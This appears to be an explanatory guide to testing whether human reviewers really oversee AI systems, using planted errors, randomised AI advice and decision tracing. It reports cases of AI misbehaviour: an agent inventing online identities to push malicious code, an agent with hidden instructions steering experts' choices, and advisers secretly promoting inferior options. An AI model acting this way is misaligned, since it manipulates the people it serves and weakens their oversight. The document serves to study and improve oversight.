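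The safest way to plant an error in AI output is to change a single fact in a real summary and leave its length, format and tone as they were. Software can then insert the altered cases at random times, including late in a shift and on busy days. Each reviewer should get different errors, since colleagues talk. Afterwards the assessor can ask reviewers which cases they thought were tests. If they caught most of the errors in cases they suspected and few in the others, their catch rate on the unsuspected cases is the better guide to their normal work.

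Frequent planted errors keep reviewers alert, which is useful, but the catch rate then describes reviewers who expect to find something. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, about 3 percent of images contained a false weapon, far more than the share of passengers who carry real ones. An assessor who wants to know how a committee performs on an ordinary day should plant errors sparingly and accept a longer test. If the bank plants one error in every 100 files, it needs 6,000 files to plant 60. Six officers each reviewing 84 files a day would finish them in 12 working days.

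Even experienced organisations struggle to make planted errors realistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third of the images had either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images where the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those where it was in a bag. A planted error is evidently easier to make realistic in a complex case than in a simple one.

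### Preventing real harm

A planted error must stay harmless even if every reviewer approves it. At airports, the system removes the false weapon once the screener has reported it, and the screener inspects the bag again. The Houston laboratory has to enter its test cartridges in a national ballistics database, so it fires them from guns that have no record in it. Otherwise, a test could link someone's gun to an invented crime.

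A bank could use a fictional applicant and set its payment system to block the loan whatever the committee decides. Somebody outside the committee should keep a list of the planted files and confirm each evening that none has gone beyond the committee. The bank also needs a plan for when someone catches a planted error, because an officer who believes a customer has committed fraud may call the police. After the test, the bank should delete the planted files from its lending statistics and from any data it uses to train the AI. A hospital should never alter a real patient's live record, but it can use old recordings or scans.

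### Counting false alarms as well as catches

The assessor also needs the false alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject, because a committee that rejected every loan would catch every planted error. The simplest way to measure it is to plant cases that experts have agreed are sound. In Houston, 89 of the first 317 test samples in blood alcohol analysis contained no alcohol, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study could not calculate a false alarm rate, because its system did not distinguish bags rejected for an oversized bottle from bags rejected for a weapon that wasn't there.

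The two rates together separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Bias towards approval is how readily the reviewer approves things in general. Psychologists usually calculate them as

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

bias towards approval = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

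where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. A sensitivity of zero means that the reviewer can't tell wrong from right at all. A positive bias means a leaning towards approval.

The table applies this to three invented committees that each review 1,000 loans, of which 50 are bad.

| Committee | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Bad loans stopped | Good loans refused | Sensitivity | Bias towards approval |
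|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 40% | 40 | 380 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Lenient | 30% | 5% | 15 | 48 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 15 | 285 | 0 | 0.5 |

The strict committee catches far more bad loans than the lenient one, but it is no better at recognising them. The lenient committee's members may understand the accounts but let doubtful cases through because refusing one takes 20 extra minutes. The random committee has the same catch rate as the lenient one without understanding anything. An assessor who only counted catches would rank the strict committee well ahead and treat the other two as equals.

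The assessor should also decide in advance how to count responses other than yes or no. For example, GAO's second ethics board asked for the results of animal tests that had never taken place. It had not yet rejected the study, but it had in effect caught the fault.

### Anthropic's planted commands

In 2026, Anthropic ran the largest published test of this kind for AI oversight, to see how people respond when Claude Code asks to run a command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

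Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5 percent. In this trial, having a person review the commands the check allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. But a decline over time would be consistent with a study of airport screeners described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre. When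 the workload was high, the screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes, and then fell faster and faster. An assessor who plants errors only at the start of a shift will probably overestimate the catch rate.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing there could do real harm. They also knew the code less well than its owner would, which makes an odd command harder to recognise. Developers protecting their own work might therefore catch more. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may be subtle.

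The trial shows that professional testers will approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones, and that a person clicking "approve" is weak evidence of control. It does not show that Claude Code's users miss 86 percent of dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the trial to support making the automated check the default. It also reports no false alarm rate for the testers or the check. The testers' result is still hard to dismiss, because even a reviewer with a strong bias towards approval should refuse a clearly dangerous command.

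People do sometimes catch an AI's malicious code outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent under test in July 2026 that invented online identities to pressure an open-source project into accepting such code. A human maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it.

### Physicians with a failing AI

The testers in Anthropic's trial faced a single bad command. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI that people have reason to trust gradually stops working. They recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help.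 The researchers said the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. The AI was always wrong in those last ten, and each case had only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its advice. They therefore caught 58 percent of its errors. Flipping a coin would have caught about 50 percent, so comparing this rate with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's trial can mislead.

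In the first ten cases, the AI was right in nine and participants were right in 8.1 on average, so the AI would have done better alone. Participants must have rejected between about 10 and 21 percent of its correct recommendations, which is their false alarm rate for those cases.

Few participants realised that anything had changed. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed it, even though in the last ten cases the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, similarly conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

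Schlicker and colleagues also tested a common proposal for keeping reviewers independent. Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. This did not help overall, and in the last ten cases these participants did worse than the others, with 52 percent correct compared with 65 percent. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. Instead, they abandoned some correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, and the researchers tentatively suggest that they took the disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes.

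The study has limits that matter for a hospital. The AI failed quickly and completely, always in the same order, and participants knew nothing about the patients beyond their age group, sex and where on the body the recording was made. A doctor with a patient in the room would have other evidence. With 24 people in each group, the study can't rule out that forming a view first helps in other tasks or after training. Still, the study is a good reason to test the measure before assuming it works.

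Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. A board should therefore include its senior members in the test, even if it assumes they are immune.

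### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a bank plants 60 errors and its officers catch none. The true catch rate might still be above zero, because officers who catch a few percent of errors could miss 60 in a row by bad luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of missing all 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049.

The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the catch rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of planted errors is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer. With only ten planted errors and no catches, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent.

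Suppose instead that the assessor sets a pass mark, planting 18 errors for each officer and requiring at least 13 catches. The table gives the binomial probability of passing for officers of different ability.

| Share of errors the officer catches in the long run | Chance of catching at least 13 of 18 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% |

The test separates an officer who catches half of all errors from one who catches 90 percent, but it is much less informative about officers in between. Good officers can also fail by chance. An officer who catches 80 percent of errors fails 13 percent of the time, and if ten such officers take the test, the chance that at least one fails is 76 percent. After a failure, it makes sense to plant more errors for that officer before drawing conclusions.

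These calculations assume that the errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the next. If all 60 errors were copies of the same missing lawsuit, the result would only apply to missing lawsuits. Similarly, testing one officer with 60 errors does not measure how well the others review. Anthropic's trial instead gave each of 1,053 people one error. That gives a precise rate for the group, between about 12 and 16 percent, but no basis for judging any individual.

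Airports have found that fair comparisons between individuals take a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, and screeners needed about 100 planted images each to reach it, provided that the images were not too easy. If the scores have consequences for someone's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Making a test *k* times as long changes its reliability *r* to

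*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If a test has a reliability of 0.7, doubling the number of planted errors raises its reliability to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times the original number. Few review boards will see that many planted errors, so most should use the results to judge the board as a whole.

### Consent and trust

Planting errors means deceiving people at work, but the whole programme need not be secret. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system was testing them but did not know which bags contained a false weapon. A bank can likewise announce that it will plant errors during the year and explain who will see the results, while withholding only the timing and the errors themselves. Schlicker and colleagues obtained their participants' consent and told them about the manipulation afterwards. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's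 data protection regulator, the ICO, for organisations that use AI, also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

GAO gave the ethics boards no warning. When Coast IRB, the one that had approved the fake study, discovered the deception in March 2009, it called the submission fraudulent and a violation of federal and state law, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. The FDA later determined that Coast itself had broken rules that protect research participants, as Relias Media reports in *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Such secrecy is easier to justify for a public investigator, who has to find out how a board treats strangers, than for an employer, who will need the staff's cooperation afterward.

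Trust also depends on what happens to people who miss an error. In the European Union, airport screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold have to take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Penalties give reviewers a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a bad loan, and to warn each other when they spot a test. If the committee misses most of the planted errors, the cause is more likely to be its workload, its software or the effort it takes to refuse a loan, which punishing the officers would not fix.

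Prompt feedback helps people learn, but it can also teach them to expect only tests. Airport screeners find out at once whether a suspicious item was a planted image. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted images of weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners keep expecting threats that the system did not plant.

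## Varying the AI's advice to measure who decides

Planted errors only work as a test where there is a right answer, because the assessor has to know that a recommendation is wrong before counting who rejected it. Many decisions have several reasonable answers. A bank can offer a borrower a smaller loan, or the full amount against extra security, and a council can choose between two sensible versions of a bylaw. If the AI recommends the smaller loan and the officer approves it, the officer may have preferred it anyway or may have gone along with the AI. Checking the file for mistakes won't show which, because both loans are reasonable.

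An assessor can test whether the loan officers or the AI are making the decisions by randomly varying the AI's advice. Officers see AI advice favoring either the smaller loan or extra security, and everything else in the file stays the same. If officers make up their own minds, both groups will choose the smaller loan about equally often. The larger the difference between the groups, the more the AI is deciding.

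### Measuring influence

Call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the chance that a person chooses A when the AI favours A, and *b* the chance that they choose A when the AI favours B. The influence of the AI's advice is then

influence = *a* − *b*.

An influence of zero means the advice makes no difference, and 100 percentage points means people always follow it. If 90 percent of officers choose the smaller loan when the AI recommends it, and 18 percent do when the AI recommends extra security, the influence is 72 points.

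Researchers often report how frequently people agreed with the AI instead. When a fair coin sets the AI's preference, the two figures are linked:

agreement = ½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*) = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*), so

influence = 2 × agreement − 1.

The officers in the example agree with the AI 90 percent of the time when it favours the smaller loan and 82 percent of the time when it favours extra security, or 86 percent overall. Doubling 0.86 and subtracting 1 gives 0.72 again. Out of 100 decisions, 72 depend on the coin and 28 would be the same however it landed. Half of those 28 match the coin by chance, so the officers agree with the AI in 72 plus 14, or 86, decisions. This interpretation assumes that nobody picks an option because the AI opposes it.

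The conversion is valid only if a coin flip set the AI's preference. In ordinary records, 86 percent agreement could occur without any influence from the AI, since the AI and the officers may favor the same option independently.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published a trial of this kind in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that people who give work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. To test this assumption, the researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code.

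The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. The board would extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent, and would otherwise discontinue it. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to. They also had to settle three other questions of method and recommend what the board should do. For each of these five decisions, a hidden coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

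According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent had instructions to raise its preferred option when the work reached that point and to make the best case the data allowed. It could not lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could drop that option if the evidence clearly went against it.

The analysts went with the agent's preference 86 percent of the time across the four choices of method, which is an influence of 72 points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83). The table gives the agreement for each choice and the influence calculated from it with the formula above.

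| Choice | The two options | Agreement with the agent | Implied influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms to cover | Those that joined the service, or all members | 81% | 62 points |

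The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). They also estimate that the agent's preference made analysts 23 points more likely to contradict their own estimate in their recommendation, but the evidence for this is weaker still (*p* = 0.110). A study would need roughly 250 people to have a good chance of detecting a 17-point effect.

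The direct effect probably understates the agent's role. Each choice of method could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent, so once an analyst had an estimate, there was little left to decide. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the agent's preferences on the four choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The analysts formally decided what to recommend, but much of the real authority lay in choices of method that a board would hardly notice. An assessor who varied only the agent's advice on the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

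### Analysts who had already taken a side

It is not surprising when someone with no opinion follows an adviser. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of the decisions, and many analysts probably hadn't formed their own view by then. In 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

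In 38 cases, though, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent did. The analyst switched 60 percent of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. The paper puts the effect at 53 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before asking the agent for help. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

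For these cases, the effect on switching is also the influence defined above. At 53 points, it is lower than 72, so having a view beforehand may offer some protection. But the analysts chose whether to state a view early, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, the physicians who had to commit to an answer first did no better overall than the others.

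Expertise did not clearly help either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's output. Both results come from small groups. They may be compatible, because an expert can recognise an invalid calculation, but expertise may not help much when an experienced colleague could defend either option.

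### Sincere explanations as evidence

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other, without letting them look back at their conversation with the agent. Of the 50, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

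Nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance. Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average. Those who departed from the agent's preferences at least once averaged 73, so confidence ratings could not be used to identify who had decided independently.

The analysts may not have been hiding anything. Most of them accurately remembered what they had chosen, and people who find an argument convincing normally repeat it without saying where it came from. Some of the arguments are also standard ones that a trained analyst would already know. Still, an assessor who read these answers would have found relevant, well-argued reasons from confident professionals, and would probably have concluded that the analysts had judged for themselves.

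The same thing happens without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', despite the agents' experience. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgement.

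Interviews and written reasons are therefore weak evidence that reviewers are independent, even when everyone is honest. The reasons are more useful if the assessor has randomised the AI's advice and compares only people who chose the same option. Suppose some loan officers chose the smaller loan after the AI argued for it, and others chose it against the AI's advice. If the first group uses the AI's arguments for the smaller loan much more often than the second, those arguments probably came from the AI. Without the second group, the assessor cannot distinguish borrowed arguments from ones the officers already knew.

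Asking what would have happened under the other option is also more useful than asking how much someone relied on AI. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) proposes a similar standard for analysts, who should be able to explain before signing why each choice fits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. A reviewer who can't do this may never have considered the alternatives. A good explanation is weaker evidence that the reviewer did consider them, because it could have come from the AI.

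### Several signatures, one AI

Organisations often ask for a second or third approval on important decisions, assuming that separate people will notice different things. If those people all consult the same AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent on the same task without hidden instructions, and it chose the same set of five options in 91 percent of runs. Five coin flips would produce any particular set only about 3 percent of the time.

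Suppose that five reviewers would be evenly split on a choice if they had no AI, and that each decides separately. All five will agree in only 6 percent of cases. Now give them the same AI, which favours A, and suppose that each follows it 86 percent of the time, as the analysts did. The chance that all five choose A is

0.86^5 ≈ 0.47.

Unanimous votes have become almost eight times as common, although nobody has learned anything new about which option is better. The option the AI recommends wins a majority in about 98 percent of cases. The AI's influence is 72 points on each reviewer but about 96 points on the outcome of the vote, because the majority outvotes the few who disagree. Adding more reviewers would increase the influence on the outcome further. The calculation assumes that reviewers do not talk to each other, and a good discussion could undo some of the effect.

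The same problem can arise between organisations. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, including in research on whether AI is safe. If three laboratories choose the same method because the same AI suggested it, a reader may mistake their matching results for independent confirmation.

An assessor can check for a shared preference without involving any reviewers, by running the institution's AI on the same case 20 times and counting how often it recommends each option. If it recommends the smaller loan 19 times, officers who consult it separately are getting the same advice. Buying a second AI system helps only if its preferences differ from the first one's, which the assessor can check the same way.

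### When it is reasonable to follow the advice

High influence does not show that people were wrong to follow the AI. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's choice made no mistake and saved time for other work. People take advice from competent colleagues in the same way, and a good reviewer sometimes changes position after hearing a good argument.

The agent may also have improved the work. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and six of them (55 percent) made a serious mistake in their method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6 percent). 新智元 adds that the graders did not know who had used AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

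This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because AI use was not randomly assigned. The 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to, and they may have differed from the AI users in skill, working habits or familiarity with the tools. The group is also so small that six out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent. The rate for the AI users is probably between 1 and 17 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the people plausibly could.

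Even if the agent prevented most of the serious mistakes, that would be a reason to use it for writing and checking code, but it would not settle who should decide what counts as productivity. A farmer with expensive machinery might define productivity differently from one with a lot of land, and the cooperative's board might have wanted to choose between their definitions. An institution can reasonably let the AI make choices that nobody cares about, as long as the institution decides which choices those are.

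Following advice is also riskier when the adviser's aims differ from the user's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. The 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an adviser. The misleading advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than 75 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful. Reviewers' satisfaction with an AI system, like their confidence, is therefore a poor safeguard against bad advice.

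### Explanations can increase deference

Organisations often ask for an AI system that explains its recommendations, so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. An experiment on innovation proposals suggests that explanations can have the opposite effect. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, relaying a Computerworld report, describes the 2026 study by researchers associated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. People who reviewed the proposals with AI recommendations rejected ideas that independent experts had supported and accepted ideas that the experts had found poor. They were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when the AI gave a written explanation for it.

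"Wrong" here means the AI disagreed with the experts, who can themselves misjudge a new idea. The result also concerns narrative explanations, and hard information, such as a link to the page of the accounts that supports a claim, may work differently. But the study is a good reason not to count an explanation as a safeguard until somebody has tested its effect.

The trial with the analysts can't separate the effect of the agent's preference from the effect of its arguments, because the agent always argued for the option it preferred. It also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The researchers suggest that agents could present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Both are plausible, and an institution could compare them by measuring the agent's influence with and without each change.

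### How far the trial's numbers carry over

The 72-point figure is for an agent with hidden instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary agent could have less influence if it presents both options more evenly, or more if it picks one without raising the choice at all. The unmodified agent's consistent choices show that ordinary agents have preferences, but not how strongly they would argue for them.

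The case was fictional and the data synthetic, so a careless analysis would not have harmed any farmer. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. A loan officer who has worked in the same town for 20 years would probably have firmer opinions. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which left some room to adjust it to early results. This matters little for the 72-point effect but more for the borderline 17-point effect.

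The trial is good evidence that an AI can determine experts' choices without their accounts reflecting it. But because 50 people made all the decisions, on a single task, it doesn't reliably show how much this happens at any particular institution, which would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

### Running the test on past cases

An institution should not randomise the AI's advice on live decisions, because a real borrower's terms could then depend on chance. Using past cases avoids this, provided the officers taking part did not originally work on them. A bank can take cases from another branch and change the names. Simulated cases also work but take longer to make realistic.

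The assessor first needs cases with two defensible options. A few experienced people outside the committee can read each file without any AI recommendation and say which option they would choose and whether they could defend the other. If nearly all of them choose the same option or consider the other a mistake, the case belongs in a test with planted errors.

For each remaining case, the assessor prepares two versions of the AI's report, one for each option. Both should contain the same true facts and be similar in length and tone. If one version is much better argued, the test will partly measure the quality of the writing, so the outside experts should compare them. Software then picks a version at random for each officer and case. It should also randomise which option appears first on the screen, since people may favour the first.

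A further group of decisions, made without a recommendation, shows what the officers would choose by themselves. If 60 percent choose the smaller loan without advice, and the bank's real AI nearly always recommends that option, the AI may have a large influence on the officers. But it changes fewer outcomes than it would if they preferred extra security.

Where the AI does several steps of the work, the assessor should vary the early ones too. For example, one version of a loan file could measure a business by its profit last year and the other by its average profit over five years, with the original figures available in both. The assessor then compares the final decisions and notes whether anyone questioned the measure.

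As with planted errors, officers should know about the exercise in advance but not its details, and the bank should keep the answers out of its lending statistics and training data. Officers who knew that a recommendation had been chosen by coin toss would have good reason to ignore it. Afterwards, the assessor should show the officers both versions and the results for the group.

### How many decisions the test needs

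With *N* decisions divided equally between the two versions, the 95 percent margin of error for the influence is at most about 2 / √*N*.

| Decisions in total | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±28 points |
| 100 | ±20 points |
| 200 | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±10 points |
| 1,600 | ±5 points |

Ten officers who each decide 20 past cases would provide 200 decisions. Suppose they choose the smaller loan in 68 of the 100 cases where the AI recommends it, and in 41 of the 100 where the AI recommends extra security. The AI's influence is then 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the true figure probably lies between 14 and 40. The AI's advice affects these officers, but most of their decisions do not depend on it. At half an hour per case, the exercise takes 100 hours of their time. Adding a group without any recommendation would take more.

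About 100 decisions are enough to distinguish an influence of 72 points from one of 20, the distinction that matters most in judging whether people still decide. Detecting smaller differences, such as the effect of adding an explanation, can take several hundred. A committee that only votes as a group produces one decision per case, so it might need years to reach 100. Its members could instead record their individual choices before discussing each case, though this would measure the AI's influence on the members rather than on the committee. As with planted errors, the assessor should spread the cases across several officers.

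A low influence can be misleading. The AI has zero influence on an officer who always offers the smaller loan, whatever the file contains, but that officer is not exercising any judgement. The average influence is also zero if half the officers follow the AI and the other half do the opposite of what it recommends. The assessor should therefore look at each officer's choices as well as the average, and check whether they change when the facts of a case do. A high influence can also mislead, because officers may follow the AI closely on choices they consider trivial. To find out whether officers have given up decisions they wanted to keep, the assessor could ask them before the test which choices matter to them, then calculate the influence for those separately. An officer could also catch most planted errors and still let the AI settle every choice between defensible options, so neither test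 can replace the other.

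## Examining boards, committees and deliberative bodies

A loan officer who reviews 84 files a day makes enough decisions in a few weeks for an assessor to measure how often the officer catches planted errors. A hospital's research ethics board might decide on 60 studies in a year, and a city council on a dozen bylaws. If an assessor planted one error in every 100 cases, the ethics board would see its first one after 20 months. A single fake study, like the one the GAO sent to three ethics boards, can expose a very weak board but can't show how often an average one fails.

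Many of the questions also have no single right answer, so planted errors can't test them. An ethics board may have to decide, for instance, whether a small risk of a stroke is acceptable for patients who would otherwise risk internal bleeding.

Much of a committee's decision is made before its members meet, when someone chooses which matters they will discuss, which evidence they will see and which options they can pick. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI systems in companies and governments increasingly do this preparatory work and gain real authority through it. Niu compares this to imperial China. After a major rebellion, Tang emperors wanted faster military communication and began sending orders through palace eunuchs instead of the slow civil service. The eunuchs started as messengers, but they came to decide which reports reached the emperor first and which waited. They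 did not always need to falsify a report to influence his decision.

### Tracing one decision backwards

An assessor can look for this kind of influence by taking one finished decision and working back from the vote to the agenda. The assessor should choose the decision, ideally at random, because the body's staff would naturally offer their best-documented one. The assessor might also add a case where the stakes were high.

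| Stage | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | What exactly did members approve, and how did it differ from the draft they received? | The signed decision and the draft |
| Debate | Which points did members raise that were not in the briefing paper? | A recording or full transcript |
| Briefing paper | Who wrote the first draft, and what did people change? | The document's version history |
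| List of options | Which options did someone drop, and why? | Earlier drafts, messages and AI session logs |
| Evidence search | What did the search find, and what did the paper leave out? | The search terms and the full list of results |
| Agenda | Who decided that the body would discuss this matter, and for how long? | The list of everything submitted, including matters that never reached a meeting |

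At each stage, the assessor notes whether a person or an AI did the work and whether anyone went back to the original documents. The assessor can follow one specific part of the decision, such as a condition that the ethics board attached to its approval. If the condition first appears in the AI's draft and nobody changed it, the idea came from the AI. The members may still have examined it and agreed, so the assessor also needs evidence that they checked it, such as a member's notes on the original study plan.

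An assessor can test whether the AI's choices mattered by repeating one stage without it. A librarian could search for the evidence again, using only the question the board had to answer. If both searches find much the same studies, the AI's selection probably made little difference. If the AI left out an important study, the assessor can ask outside experts to decide the case, giving half of them the original briefing paper and half a version that includes the missing study. This is better than asking the board members whether they would have voted differently, because they will want to defend the votes they cast.

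Tracing one decision can show how it was made, but not how often decisions are made that way. If the assessor traces ten decisions chosen at random and finds that members influenced none of them, members could still be influencing up to about a quarter of all decisions.

### Boards that almost always agree

Boards that nearly always approve what they receive existed long before AI, and research on them helps show what is normal. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) coded 2,459 decisions and updates from the complete minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered a year at each company, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in all, and reported what each person said.

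These boards received only one option for 99 percent of their decisions. They voted fully or partly against the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of decisions, and 3.3 percent of votes were not unanimous. On business matters, they rejected only 1 percent of proposals. One chief executive chose a new strategic partner for the company and told the board afterwards. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

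The minutes also show activity before the vote, so the boards may have been more than a formality despite these figures. Boards asked for more information on 8 percent of the items they discussed and took some initiative on 8.1 percent, for example by revising the terms of a lease. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

The 63 percent sounds far more impressive than the 8 percent, but the two figures are consistent. A meeting covered about six items on average. If a board takes some active step on roughly 16 percent of items, the chance of at least one such step in a meeting is

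1 − 0.84^6 ≈ 0.65.

A body can therefore raise its share of "active meetings" just by having longer agendas. An assessor should count activity per agenda item, not per meeting, and should count requests for more information separately from changes to the decision.

A board may vote near-unanimously because it has given in or because it has already bargained for the changes it wanted. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, which the researchers coded as a disagreement. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. A hypothetical third board could persuade its chief executive to cut the budget a week before the vote, then approve it unanimously. The last two votes would look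 identical, but comparing the first draft of the budget with the final one would show whether the board had obtained cuts.

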